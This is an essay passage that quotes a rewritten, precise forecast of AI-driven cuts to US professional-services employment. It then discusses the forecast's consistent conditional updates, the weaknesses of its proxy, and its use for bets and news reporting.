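> I expect AI to cause deep cuts in American office jobs. I will count this as happening in the first calendar year when average employment in professional and business services, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports it, is at least 25% below its 2026 average. I give this a 10% chance by the end of 2029 and a 32% chance by the end of 2031. My median is 2034, and the most likely single year is 2031, at 12%. I give a 25% chance that it will not happen by 2050. I also give a 25% chance that the 2027 average, due early in 2028, will be at least 3% below the 2026 average. If it is, I will raise my figure for the end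 of 2031 from 32% to 56%. If it isn't, I will cut that figure to 24%. In March 2025 I told a conference that these cuts would come by 2028. I moved the date because law firms have been slower to change how they work than I expected. I own 8% of my company and can sell my shares from June 2027. I have promised to keep our customers' data confidential, but no agreement stops me from criticising AI or the companies that make it. If the Bureau changes its categories, the labour economist Ruth Adeyemi will decide which figures count. She has agreed to do this and has named a successor. I will post the result at the top of this page, whether I was right or wrong.

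Roth's planned revisions are consistent with her present forecast, because the two possible figures average out to it:

0.25 × 56% + 0.75 × 24% = 32%

The rewritten forecast is more than ten times as long as the original and much less alarming. Most listeners would have taken "the next few years" as a confident forecast for 2029 or so, and Roth gives that only a 10% chance. The proxy still has weaknesses. Firms might cut pay and hours instead of jobs, or move the work abroad, and the employment figures would not show why employment changed.

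A sceptic who puts the chance of deep cuts in office jobs by the end of 2031 at 10% could now offer Roth a bet at four to one. Those odds imply a 20% chance, which is between the sceptic's figure and Roth's, so both would expect to gain. A journalist with room for one sentence could write that Roth, who sells AI software, gives deep cuts in office jobs a 32% chance by the end of 2031, after saying in 2025 that they would come by 2028.
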